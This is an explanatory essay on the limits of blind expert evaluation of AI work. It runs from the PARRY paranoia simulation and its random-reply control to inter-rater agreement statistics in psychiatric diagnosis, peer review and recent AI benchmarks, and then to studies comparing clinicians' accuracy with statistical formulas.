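# Can expert judges tell competent AI work from merely plausible AI work?

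## What blind expert tests ask, and an early example from psychiatry

In a blind test, the judge does not know who or what produced the work. Researchers often use blind tests to compare an AI system with professionals. They show a diagnosis, a legal memo or a piece of code that the system wrote to professionals in that field, and hide its source so that the judges' opinions about machines do not affect the verdict. If the experts cannot tell the system's work from a colleague's, or like it as much, the usual conclusion is that the system matches professionals.

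That conclusion assumes that an expert who looks at a piece of work can see whether it is good. Experts often can, but a judge may also approve a page because it looks like good work, and nobody can tell from the verdict alone which happened. Psychiatrists and computer scientists ran into this difficulty more than fifty years ago with a program called PARRY.

### A simulated patient

In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his group at Stanford University built PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how PARRY worked and a blind test of it.

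The interviewer typed one sentence at a time, in ordinary English. PARRY searched each sentence for words and phrases that its builders had sorted into malevolent, benevolent and neutral patterns. Malevolent patterns covered humiliation (an insult, or a question about the patient's sex life), subjugation (a remark that the patient belonged in a hospital) and physical threat (talk of electric shocks, or of the Mafia knowing where he was). The program kept running scores for fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised anger, a threat raised fear, and either one raised mistrust. A kind or neutral sentence lowered all three. PARRY then picked its reply from lists of ready-made sentences, based on the three scores, the type of sentence it had just received and the topics already covered. For instance, high anger with moderate fear and mistrust led to a list of hostile replies such as "Do you know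 what you are doing?" If no pattern matched, the program asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the topic, or brought up a new one. PARRY had a weak setting, which produced hints of suspicion, and a strong one, which added a delusion about the Mafia and made the scores rise faster.

Colby meant these rules as a theory of paranoia. If a program that follows them behaves like a patient, the rules may explain what goes on in the patient. So Colby and Hilf counted a simulation as successful when expert judges could not distinguish it from its natural counterpart, "at least to the degree measured" by the tests in use.

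Eight psychiatrists each interviewed one real patient and PARRY by teletype, a typewriter linked to a computer, without knowing that either was a program. Colby and Hilf then mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 board-certified psychiatrists, chosen at random from a professional directory, told them that one interview in each pair was with a computer, and asked which. Forty-one answered, and 21 of them were right. Because psychiatrists might know patients but not programs, Colby and Hilf also sent the pairs to 100 randomly chosen members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. Sixty-seven answered, and 32 were right. Both groups did about as well as chance, although with 41 answers the psychiatrists' true rate might have been anywhere from about 36% to 66%.

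The two transcripts that Colby and Hilf printed make this result a little surprising. The patient begins with the Hell's Angels, who he believes have a contract out on his life, and stays on that subject. He says they approached him at the hospital and told him to leave or they would shoot him, and that his parents told him not to worry. When the psychiatrist says it is nice to have reassuring parents, the patient asks, "What do you mean by reassuring?" PARRY, under the name Harold Smith, says that people get on his nerves. When asked to talk about himself, he answers, "I went to the track at Bay Meadows a while back," which leads to crooked gambling and then to gangsters. When asked how he likes the hospital, he answers, "I don't communicate very much with others."

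Anyone who knows how PARRY works can fairly easily tell its replies from the patient's. The patient responds to what the doctor has just said. PARRY's replies are coherent while the interview stays on a stored topic, but then they drift away from the question. Paranoid patients are guarded and also evade topics, so PARRY's failures to understand a question can look like symptoms. Few other conditions Colby could have chosen would have disguised those failures as well.

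*Validation* (1974), a draft book chapter by Colby, quotes the interviewing psychiatrists' taped remarks, which give some idea of how this worked. One psychiatrist asked the strong version of PARRY why it had brought up the underworld, and it responded by asking what information he had on the underworld. The psychiatrist took this for evasiveness, common in paranoia and "pretty characteristic". A few lines later PARRY produced a plain non sequitur. The psychiatrist called it one, then suggested that the patient had perhaps become too defensive to answer directly. This was reasonable, since nobody had told him that he might be talking to a program, but he was the one who made the reply make sense, not PARRY.

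The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had described this habit before PARRY existed, when writing about ELIZA, his program that played a psychotherapist. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) wrote that people at the keyboard credit their partner with background knowledge and reasoning ability, which gives the program's responses "vestments of plausibility". He added that there are limits to how far they will defend the illusion. He also explained that a psychiatric interview suits a programmer because the program needs no stock of facts about the world.

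By 1974 critics were making much the same complaint about PARRY. As Colby (1974) described it in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, the program answers a few questions well and people assume that it could answer the rest, so the performance is a conjuring trick. Colby partly agreed. He wrote that PARRY did reasonably well at being paranoid and at being a patient, but failed at being a person because it knew too little.

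### Who counts as an expert judge

The test also made things easy for PARRY in ways unrelated to paranoia. Colby recorded in *Validation* that an assistant corrected the interviewers' spelling before their messages reached the program, which could not handle errors. Only three patients served as the human comparison, and one of them took part six times. The judges who had to spot the machine could only read the interviews and could not question either party themselves.

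Colby and Hilf recognized the larger problem, asking, "But who is an expert judge?" For psychiatry, they started with certified psychiatrists, but cautioned that a judge's expertise means little where experts disagree about what they are judging. Paranoia seemed to avoid this difficulty, since psychiatrists reading teletyped interviews had agreed almost unanimously about which of two patients was more paranoid. But telling a program from a patient is a different skill, and neither the psychiatrists, who knew how patients talk, nor the computer scientists, who knew what programs could do, had been trained in it. Colby and Hilf suggested that ideal judges would know both fields and conduct the interviews themselves, and said that their program would not pass such a test.

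The program's own builders conceded that they expected a different outcome without the restrictions, so the chance-level result should be read as a finding about one program and one kind of judge under those restrictions.

### Random replies

A stronger reason for doubt came from a later control by Colby and Hilf, reported in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (1973). They built a second program, RANDOM-PARRY, which replied with sentences picked at random from PARRY's stock, regardless of what the interviewer typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it. Colby and Hilf paired these transcripts with interviews of real patients and sent them to 200 psychiatrists, asking which was the machine. Of the 69 who answered, 34 were right and 35 were wrong.

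RANDOM-PARRY served as a control item, a piece of work of known quality (in this case bad) that tests the judges. Its sentences in random order did just as well as PARRY, so the result of 21 out of 41 gives little support to the claim that PARRY was a good imitation. Colby concluded in *Validation* that when a random model passes a test, the test is probably weak. He later wrote that judges accept almost anything as human because nobody had worked out what human behaviour over a teletype looks like.

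The psychiatrists could still detect differences in paranoia, which is within their own field. In an earlier round, before anyone had told them a computer was involved, psychiatrists read transcripts and rated how paranoid each patient was on a scale from 0 to 9. They rated the strong version of PARRY as more paranoid than the real patients and the weak version as less paranoid, and they almost always gave a zero to patients who were not paranoid.

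Colby and Hilf then asked another 400 psychiatrists more specific questions about PARRY, using ratings on twelve qualities that clinicians commonly use. They also collected ratings of RANDOM-PARRY on four of those qualities. For "thought disorder", the psychiatrists gave RANDOM-PARRY an average of 5.94 and the patients paired with it 2.99, while PARRY scored 3.78 and its paired patients 2.29. The judges also rated PARRY as angrier, more suspicious, more bizarre and less deluded than the patients. On how badly the "patient" understood language, PARRY's ratings did not differ significantly from RANDOM-PARRY's, although with 43 raters in one group and 25 in the other, the study could have missed a real difference.

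So psychiatrists who rated the random transcripts as far more disordered than the patients' could still do no better than chance at saying which was the machine. A likely explanation is that the question requires two steps. The judge has to notice a difference between the transcripts, and then has to know which one a machine is more likely to have produced. Someone who sees that one patient is badly confused, but doesn't know whether confusion suggests a computer or a very ill man, will guess and be right about 50% of the time, as they would if the two transcripts had been alike.

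Colby and Hilf had never considered the machine question very useful. They explained that they ran it to satisfy the curiosity of colleagues in artificial intelligence. The ratings showed them where the program was weak, but a verdict of "indistinguishable" did not help them improve it.

### Three questions for a judge

The mailing to the 100 psychiatrists was an *identification test*, a blind test in which the judge says which piece of work came from the machine. Much of the recent evidence about AI comes from other kinds of blind test. In a *preference test*, the judge says which of two pieces of work is better. In an *acceptance test*, the judge says whether a piece of work is good enough to use, publish or pay for. An early acceptance test in medicine was the 1979 blinded evaluation of MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. Specialists in infectious disease judged its prescriptions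 alongside those of human prescribers, without knowing the source of each.

People often describe the results of all three tests as the machine "matching" experts, but an identification test doesn't measure quality. A judge can recognise a machine's answer by its phrasing and still think it better, or fail to recognise it and think both answers poor. In preference and acceptance tests, judges are asked about quality, and the problem is what they base their judgments on.

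*Competent work* does what it is meant to do, such as a proof that holds, code that runs, or advice that helps. *Plausible work* looks competent, whether or not it is. Most competent work is also plausible, which is why appearance is a useful guide in ordinary life. The difficult cases are plausible pieces that fail at their purpose, and the value of a blind test depends on how well it detects them.

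The right way to test PARRY depends on its purpose, and Colby had at least two in mind. One was to let students practise on it before they interviewed patients. Colby and Hilf noted that for this purpose it would be enough to evaluate how well the program teaches, which does not require anyone to mistake it for a person. The other purpose was to explain paranoia. Colby's theory was that paranoid thinking is a way of warding off humiliation, and he predicted that people who had become less sensitive to humiliation would be less prone to it. A clinician could test that prediction, and the result would be far more direct evidence about the theory than any number of psychiatrists' guesses about whether a transcript came from a patient or the program.

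A simulation is also an unusual product because resemblance is part of its purpose, so Colby had some reason to ask whether PARRY could pass for a patient. An antibiotic prescription has to suit the infection, whether or not it resembles a doctor's, and one that no doctor would have written might suit it better.

### From Turing's game to the expert's version

The identification test goes back to a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing, who wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with one that people could settle by experiment. Colby and Hilf pointed out that the paper contains two games. In the less familiar one, a judge exchanges typed messages with a woman and with a man pretending to be a woman, and has to say which is the woman. A computer then takes the man's place, and it succeeds if judges are wrong as often as they were with the man, whose results serve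 as a human baseline. In the version now known as the Turing test, the judge only has to say which party is the machine.

Turing's proposal is attractive because the judge needs no theory of intelligence and can ignore how the machine works inside. Weizenbaum's experience with his chatbot ELIZA led him to doubt the proposal. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. He concluded that an exchange could be convincing even if only one side understood it.

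The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum objected to Turing's test for a different reason in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003). He argued that human intelligence has many dimensions, and that Turing's judge has to combine them all into one verdict about humanness. Feigenbaum had spent his career on expert systems, programs that apply a large store of specialist knowledge to a narrow task. He wrote that some of them performed at a world-class level, and that one did important service in planning for NATO's air operations centre during the Bosnian campaign. None would have passed Turing's test, though RANDOM-PARRY had got through an identification test with no competence at all.

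His remedy was to keep the format of the game but use different players. A computer competes with an elite scientist, a member of one of the US National Academies, and another member from the same field judges. The judge poses problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague, and then has to say which player is the human. The contest takes place in three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology, and the computer meets the challenge if the judge in at least one field cannot reliably tell the two apart. The players may use the field's jargon, so that general command of language does not affect the result.

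Feigenbaum's test fixes much of what was wrong with the PARRY test, because the judge knows the subject and asks questions that test the quality of the reasoning. But the judge still has to identify which answers come from the computer. Feigenbaum noticed that a computer far more intelligent than the scientist would therefore fail, because it would give itself away by offering correct solutions and theories that no human had yet reached. To tell that such work was valuable, the judge would have to follow the explanation or test the theory by experiment.

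Expert questioners do not entirely remove the problem even when both players are human, as the sociologist Harry Collins found in the mid-2000s. Collins had spent about two decades among gravitational-wave physicists, attending their conferences and discussing their work, but he did not know enough mathematics to do research in the field. The essay *faking versus making* describes a test he then took. Physicists in the field wrote half a dozen questions, which Collins and a physicist answered by email without looking anything up. A jury of other physicists read the answers and, as a group, failed to pick out the physicist.

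Collins could discuss the subject well, and nothing suggests that the judges were careless or read sense into nonsense, as PARRY's interviewers had. He called this ability to hold a sensible and useful conversation about a field *interactional expertise*, and distinguished it from *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the field's work. The border between the two is not sharp, and *faking versus making* gives the example of a senior scientist who runs a laboratory, hires its staff and has not carried out an experiment for ten years. But the difference becomes plain at certain moments, above all when somebody has to solve a problem that the existing literature does not cover. Six questions answered from general knowledge included no such moment, so the physicists on the jury had no occasion to use their own contributory expertise.

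## How often experts agree, and what agreement proves

Few blind tests include a control item like RANDOM-PARRY. Researchers more often support their results by reporting how often the judges agreed with each other. High agreement suggests that the judges were responding to something in the work rather than guessing, but they may have been responding to something other than its quality.

Agreement between judges, or between one judge's verdicts on different days, measures *reliability*. *Validity* is how well verdicts track the quality they are supposed to measure. Verdicts need some reliability to be valid, since two judges who contradict each other cannot both be right, but reliable verdicts can still be invalid. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), a study of how reliably psychiatrists diagnose, gives the example of fever. Clinicians can agree on who has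 a fever without having found a disease that all those patients share.

### Agreement beyond chance

Judges agree some of the time by luck. Suppose two judges never look at the work, and each approves 90% of it at random. Both will approve 81% of the pieces and both will reject 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time. *Kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

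Kappa is 1 when judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. The two careless judges would score about 0.

The DSM is the American Psychiatric Association's manual of diagnoses. Trials of its fifth edition took place at 11 academic centres. Two clinicians at the same centre interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis, and each recorded which disorders the patient had. The table shows four results, each from a single site. The first two columns of figures come from the trials, and the other two are calculated from them.

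| Diagnosis and site | Share of patients diagnosed | Kappa | Chance agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder, UCLA | 19% | 0.80 | 69% | 94% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder, Houston | 42% | 0.69 | 51% | 85% |
| Major depressive disorder, Houston | 36% | 0.25 | 54% | 65% |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, UCLA | 10% | −0.04 | 82% | 81% |

Clinicians agreed more often about mixed anxiety-depressive disorder than about major depression, but only because they rarely diagnosed it. When one clinician did diagnose it, a second was no more likely than chance to agree. For major depression in Houston, the second clinician would have agreed about 52% of the time, and for post-traumatic stress disorder about 82%.

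Across all sites, kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depression and roughly zero for mixed anxiety-depressive disorder. Agreement on some diagnoses varied a lot between sites. Kappa for borderline personality disorder was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston, so a kappa depends on the particular judges and patients as well as the criteria.

People disagree about what counts as a good kappa. In the DSM-5 trials, values from 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good" and values from 0.20 to 0.39 as "questionable". A critical letter, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, pointed out that researchers studying children's skin lesions had called 0.39 to 0.43 "poor", and argued that psychiatry would be "taking a step backward" if it accepted such values. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* answers comparisons with earlier editions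 by noting that the DSM-IV trials used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians, and often had two clinicians rate the same videotaped interview. This fairly explains why the newer kappas are lower, but a patient's diagnosis of depression can still depend on which clinician was free.

### Interviews, journals and conferences

Agreement among job interviewers also depends on whether they see the same performance. *Employment interview reliability* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2013) combined 125 reliability coefficients covering 32,428 people. Like kappa, these coefficients reach 1 when interviewers agree perfectly. They averaged 0.74 for interviewers on the same panel and 0.44 for those who met the candidate separately. Panel members all hear the same answers, so if a candidate has a bad morning, they all see it. Blind tests of AI usually resemble the panel, because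 the judges read the same document. Their agreement doesn't show how much the system's work would vary if someone gave it the same task again.

Journal reviewers also read the same document, but they agree only slightly more often than chance would predict. In *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) gathered 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean kappa of 0.17. They explain this as agreement on 17% more manuscripts than chance would predict, which is slightly off. Kappa measures how far agreement rises from chance toward perfect agreement, so if chance alone gave 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.17 would mean 58.5%. Larger studies found lower reliability, so encouraging results from small studies may not be typical.

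The most direct evidence on committees comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) analysed the 2014 experiment, which they ran as conference chairs. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101, so they agreed on 74%. Because each committee rejected about three-quarters of the papers, they would have agreed on 61% by chance alone. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.33.

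*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them (23.0%). Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement. Kappa was again about a third. The 23.0% figure counts 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Disagreement rises to 26.6% without those papers, but both committees would probably have rejected most of them.

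In both years, about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. Many of these were borderline. In 2021 the area chairs, who recommended the decisions, could mark that a paper might move up or down, and allowing for those marks cuts the disagreement to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite conclusions. The committees agreed least on which papers were best. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, with only 3 in common, which is barely better than random selection.

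Reviewers disagree partly because they notice different things. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares the two sets of reviews for accepted papers from the 2021 experiment. About one in eight of a reviewer's points reappeared exactly in the other committee's reviews, and about one in three reappeared at some level of detail. One committee may have found a missing comparison and the other a weak argument, and both may have been right, so different verdicts do not always mean that somebody misread the paper.

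Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of each score was personal to the reviewer by treating it as the sum of the paper's quality, the reviewer's general leniency or harshness, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, quality and personal opinion contributed almost equally to the variation in scores. They call the quality part "objective", but they measured only what reviewers' scores had in common. If every reviewer liked papers on a fashionable topic, that preference would count as objective quality.

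### From agreement to accuracy

In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts compare AI work with a professional's without being told which is which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that two experts who judged the same piece agreed 71% of the time. With some assumptions, we can estimate how accurate such judges are.

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that each judge finds it with probability *a*, and that the judges make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

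agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Setting this equal to 0.71 gives an *a* of about 82%. On these assumptions, the experts are wrong nearly one time in five.

The equation has a second solution, 18%, because judges who are right 18% of the time agree with each other as often as judges who are right 82% of the time. Such low accuracy is implausible for GDPval's experts, but ruling it out requires a reason to trust them other than their agreement.

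A weaker conclusion holds even if the errors are not independent. Whenever two judges pick opposite sides, one of them is wrong. If they do so in 29% of comparisons, at least 14.5% of all their verdicts are wrong, and their average accuracy cannot exceed 85.5%. Agreement alone proves nothing more about their average accuracy except that it is at least 14.5%, which is too low to be useful.

The 71% may overstate how often experts would agree if they had to pick a winner, because they could also declare a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the expert prefers the AI's work, 0 if the expert prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is one minus the gap between two experts' scores, averaged over pairs of verdicts. If one expert picks a winner and the other calls a tie, that counts as half an agreement, the same as the average result if the undecided expert flipped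 a coin. Two ties count as full agreement, although two experts flipping coins would match only half the time. If both experts called a tie in 10% of comparisons, having them flip coins instead would lower their agreement to about 66%, and the estimate of *a* to 78%.

The 71% agreement figure also combines strong and weak models, and agreement was highest for the weak ones. Experts rated the work of GPT-4o, the weakest of the OpenAI models, better than the professional's only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two judges who each picked the model's work at random 12.5% of the time would agree 78% of the time. For GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, they would agree 52% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, less applicable here because their scores are ordered, but weighted versions of kappa exist for such scores. For a model near parity with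 professionals, where chance agreement is about 50%, even 71% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.4.

In a follow-up exercise, other experts judged tasks on which GPT-5's work had lost to the professional's, and in 23% of their ratings they said GPT-5's work was better. That is close to the roughly 24% one would expect if judges disagree 29% of the time, equally in both directions, and the model loses about 61% of comparisons.

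### What noise does to a win rate

Errors by judges also change the main result of a preference test, the *win rate*, which is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the machine's work. Let *q* be the share in which the machine's work really is better. The machine wins when its work is better and the judge sees this, or when its work is worse and the judge makes a mistake:

observed win rate = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

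With an *a* of 82%, a machine that is truly better in 25% of comparisons appears to win 34%, and one that is truly better in 75% appears to win 66%. A machine whose work was worse every time would still appear to win 18%. Noise pulls every result towards 50%, so weak machines look better than they are and strong ones look worse. The distance from 50% is multiplied by 2*a* − 1, which is 0.64 in this case.

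GPT-4o's 12.5% is below that minimum. Ties may explain some of the gap, since the 12.5% leaves them out, but the more likely explanation is that the experts were more than 82% accurate when GPT-4o's work was plainly worse. If so, they were probably less than 82% accurate on the closer comparisons. If their accuracy, *a*, were 70%, a machine that is truly better in 25% of comparisons would appear to win 40% of them, and many readers would conclude that it had nearly caught up.

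A result of 50% is the hardest to interpret. Judges who compared two equally good sets of work perfectly would produce it, but so would judges who couldn't tell good work from bad.

### When nearly everything fails

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work on a freelance project. They report 94.4% agreement among the judges, which they describe as showing high reliability. At the time, judges accepted the best agent's work on 2.5% of projects and the worst agent's on 0.8%.

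Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree on 95.1% of them (0.025² + 0.975²). If each passed 0.8%, they would agree on 98.4%. At either pass rate, the judges' 94.4% agreement is no better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair, because the published pass rates come from a majority of three judges, and an individual judge may have passed more. If each judge passed 4%, chance agreement would be 92.3% and kappa would be about 0.27. Mazeika and colleagues had also revised their instructions until the judges agreed at least 85% of the time on a sample of projects, but judges who rejected every project without opening it would have agreed 100% of the time.

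The judges were still probably right about most of these projects. Many of the failures were obvious, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Two of the researchers also rechecked 50 comparisons and found no wrongly rejected work. A sample of that size can rule out an error rate above 5.8%, but that limit is more than twice the best agent's pass rate, so the true pass rate could still have been considerably higher than the published one. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves. Agreement will also become more informative, because at a pass rate of 40%, judges would agree by chance only 52% of the time.

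Critics object to kappa in lopsided cases like this. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether comments in reviews of scientific papers were correct. Where two scientists judged the same comment, they agreed 85.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.28. These figures imply that they marked about 89% of comments as correct, so chance alone would produce about 80% agreement. Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.82 for the same verdicts. When nearly all verdicts are the same, the estimate of chance agreement is high in kappa and very low in AC1.

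*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues for statistics of the second kind, and concludes from them that peer review is more reliable than people think. An editor who wants to know whether two reviewers will usually recommend the same thing can reasonably use AC1. But testing whether judges catch plausible work that fails requires checking whether they pick out the same few failures. In the study of review comments, when one scientist marked a comment as wrong, the second agreed only about 36% of the time. At the medical journal, too, the referees agreed substantially about acceptance but not about rejection.

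Ratings on a scale have a similar problem when all the scores are high. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated management advice from AI models, mostly near the top of the scale. The average correlation between two experts was 0.158, while an AI judge's scores correlated 0.715 with the experts' average. The paper concludes that the AI judge tracked expert opinion better than the experts tracked one another. But the average of 16 experts' scores is much steadier than one expert's scores. It is fairer to compare the AI judge with a typical expert, whose scores would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, given the low correlation between experts. The AI judge still does better, though by less than the paper suggests.

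### When judges do no better than chance

The 41 psychiatrists who tried to pick out PARRY performed at chance level. A test of this size would often miss a real ability to tell the program from a patient, so the result does not show that psychiatrists lack that ability.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. To beat chance at the usual 5% level, at least 28 of the 41 psychiatrists had to be right. If psychiatrists could identify the machine 65% of the time, a group of 41 would reach 28 only about 40% of the time, and if their true rate were 60%, less than 20% of the time. To have 80% power to detect a true rate of 60%, Colby and Hilf would have needed nearly 200 answers.

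Researchers can easily find no difference if they ask few people. To claim equivalence, they should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If the limit were 10 percentage points either side of 50%, they would need nearly 100 answers even if the result were exactly 50%. PARRY's interval, about 36% to 66%, extends beyond that limit at both ends.

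Disagreement between judges makes differences in quality harder to detect. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) tests whether extra skills improve AI agents' work on a lung-cancer research task. Two experts scored the agents' overall work 0.39 points higher with the skills, but their scores for the same piece differed by 0.67 points on average. A large enough sample can reveal an effect smaller than the usual gap between judges, because their random differences average out. This sample was small, and the paper rightly treats its result as exploratory.

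### When judges share a bias

The accuracy calculations so far assume that judges err independently. Judges who trained in the same way or like the same style may make the same errors, which raises their agreement but lowers their accuracy. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers by their number of references. The committees would agree almost perfectly but make poor decisions. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* that judges can also be perfectly consistent by giving everything the same label.

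Judges who share a preference for better-looking work can agree more often while being right less often. Suppose two judges are each right 82% of the time and agree about 70% of the time. If in 30% of comparisons both instead choose the better-looking piece, and that piece is the better one only half the time, their agreement rises to 79% and their accuracy falls to 72%. Experts in GDPval agreed 71% of the time. If 30% of their comparisons worked this way, their accuracy would be about 64%, not 82%.

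The effect on win rates is worse, because a shared bias pulls results towards whoever produces the favoured look rather than towards parity. Suppose the machine's work is better in only 25% of comparisons, but in 30% of all comparisons the judges choose it for its looks, regardless of quality. The machine then wins about 54%. Adding judges cancels out independent errors but not the shared bias, so it would only give a more precise estimate of the same 54%.

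Researchers can compare AI judges' verdicts with each other and with experts' verdicts. *APRES* (2026) reports that AI review committees contradicted one another less than the human committees at NeurIPS had, especially when the models came from the same family. This result alone could mean that the models were better reviewers or that they had the same habits.

For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers to compare anonymous literature reviews by humans and AI systems on topics they knew. Language models then judged some of the same comparisons. On overall usefulness, two AI judges, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with each other 74.7% of the time, but Qwen3 agreed with the experts only 60.6% of the time. If the experts were right and the two models erred independently, the models could have agreed at most about 61% of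 the time, however accurate DeepSeek was. That limit is rough because it ignores ties, but the models' agreement exceeded it by enough to suggest that they shared some preference that the experts did not.

The experts ranked the human drafts first of ten sources, ahead of GPT-5.2, while Qwen3 ranked GPT-5.2 first and the human drafts eighth. Zhao and colleagues suspect that AI judges favour the kind of fluent, well-formatted text that AI systems write. The agreement figures fit this explanation, but they don't show which feature of the text was responsible.

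The experts agreed with one another only 55.6% of the time on whether the cited literature supported a draft's claims, while the AI judges agreed with one another 74.7% of the time. Choosing judges by agreement alone would therefore sometimes have favored the models. However, the models' bias varies. Without any special preparation, GPT-5.4's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rankings for overall usefulness correlated with the experts' at 0.77 and 0.81, compared with 0.47 for Qwen3's.

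The experts agreed on overall usefulness 86.1% of the time, which Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that the experts' verdicts were not mostly noise. The instructions had also warned the experts not to be swayed by surface fluency. But they might also agree this often if they shared a preference, perhaps for surveys arranged the way their field usually arranges them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that an AI judge built to imitate these experts could entrench familiar styles and discourage unconventional but valuable work.

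## How accurately experts judge in psychiatry, finance and hiring

Researchers can measure how often experts are right only if they have a *ground truth*, an independent standard that settles each case. A brain scan can settle a diagnosis, later returns can settle the choice of a fund manager, and job performance can settle a hiring decision. Psychologists and economists have compared many thousands of expert judgments with standards like these.

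In some of these studies, experts judged something that was already true or false, such as whether a patient had brain damage. In most of them, experts made forecasts, and a sound forecast could still turn out wrong because of later events. Judging finished work is usually more like diagnosis than forecasting, so the studies of diagnosis are the best place to start.

### Detecting brain damage, real and faked

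In 1959 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested whether clinical psychologists could detect brain damage from the Bender-Gestalt test, in which a patient copies a set of geometric figures. He asked 22 people to sort the drawings of 30 patients, half of whom had brain damage, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The four staff psychologists were right 65% of the time, the ten trainees 70%, and the eight secretaries and others with no training in psychology 67%.

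Four psychologists are too few to rule out a modest advantage over secretaries. Goldberg also gave the drawings to a leading authority on the test, who got 25 of 30 right (83%). Someone whose true accuracy was 67% would do that well only about 4% of the time, so he probably saw something in the drawings that the others missed. Most researchers would have accepted the staff psychologists as expert judges, but their qualifications apparently didn't help on this task.

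Leli and Filskov (1984), in *Clinical detection of intellectual deterioration associated with brain damage*, made a similar comparison using intelligence-test results, and added a formula. They set the formula's weights using one group of patients, and it was right 83% of the time on new ones. With the same test results, experienced clinicians were right 58% of the time and inexperienced ones 63%. When they could also see the formula's answer, the experienced clinicians improved to 75% and the inexperienced ones to 68%. Because the formula used the same scores, missing information can't explain why the clinicians were less accurate than it was.

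Faust, Hart and Guilmette (1988) asked three healthy children, aged 9 to 12, to do badly on a set of neuropsychological tests, with hardly any advice on how. Of the 42 neuropsychologists who then reviewed the results, 93% judged them abnormal, and most of that group blamed brain dysfunction. None of the 42 concluded that the child was faking.

The neuropsychologists never met the children, and in a clinic they might have noticed a child who was not trying. A more serious problem is that every case was fake, so judges who diagnosed brain damage in everyone would have produced much the same figures as judges who were good at telling real patients from healthy children but had never considered faking.

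Heaton and colleagues had avoided this problem in 1978 by asking ten neuropsychologists to review test results from both 16 people with head injuries and 16 volunteers who were pretending to have one. The judges' accuracy ranged from about chance to about 20 percentage points above it. A formula based on the scores separated the two groups perfectly, but Heaton and colleagues had fitted it to the same 32 people, so it would almost certainly have done worse on new ones.

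Neuropsychologists now have tests designed to catch faking. In the Test of Memory Malingering, a person looks at 50 simple drawings and then picks out each one from a pair. The task seems hard, but most people with real memory problems do well on it. Someone who remembered nothing would get about 25 right by guessing, so a person who gets only 10 right almost certainly recognised the correct drawings and avoided them.

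A more famous study of faking is much weaker evidence, because its figures are unreliable. The psychologist David Rosenhan reported in 1973 that eight healthy people, including himself, had got into psychiatric hospitals by claiming to hear voices, and that the staff had failed to notice they were sane. The journalist Susannah Cahalan investigated the study for her book *The Great Pretender* (2019). Rosenhan's hospital record showed that he had described much worse symptoms than he admitted in print, including suicidal thoughts. Cahalan could trace only one of the other seven participants, and she suspects that Rosenhan invented some of the rest. She also found a ninth, who had liked his hospital and whom Rosenhan had dropped from the results.

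### Clinicians and formulas

Leli and Filskov's formula was one of many that researchers have tested against clinicians. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of making a prediction from a file of facts about a person. A clinician can read the file and form an opinion, or someone can apply a fixed rule, such as a weighted sum, to the facts. In all but one study, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better.

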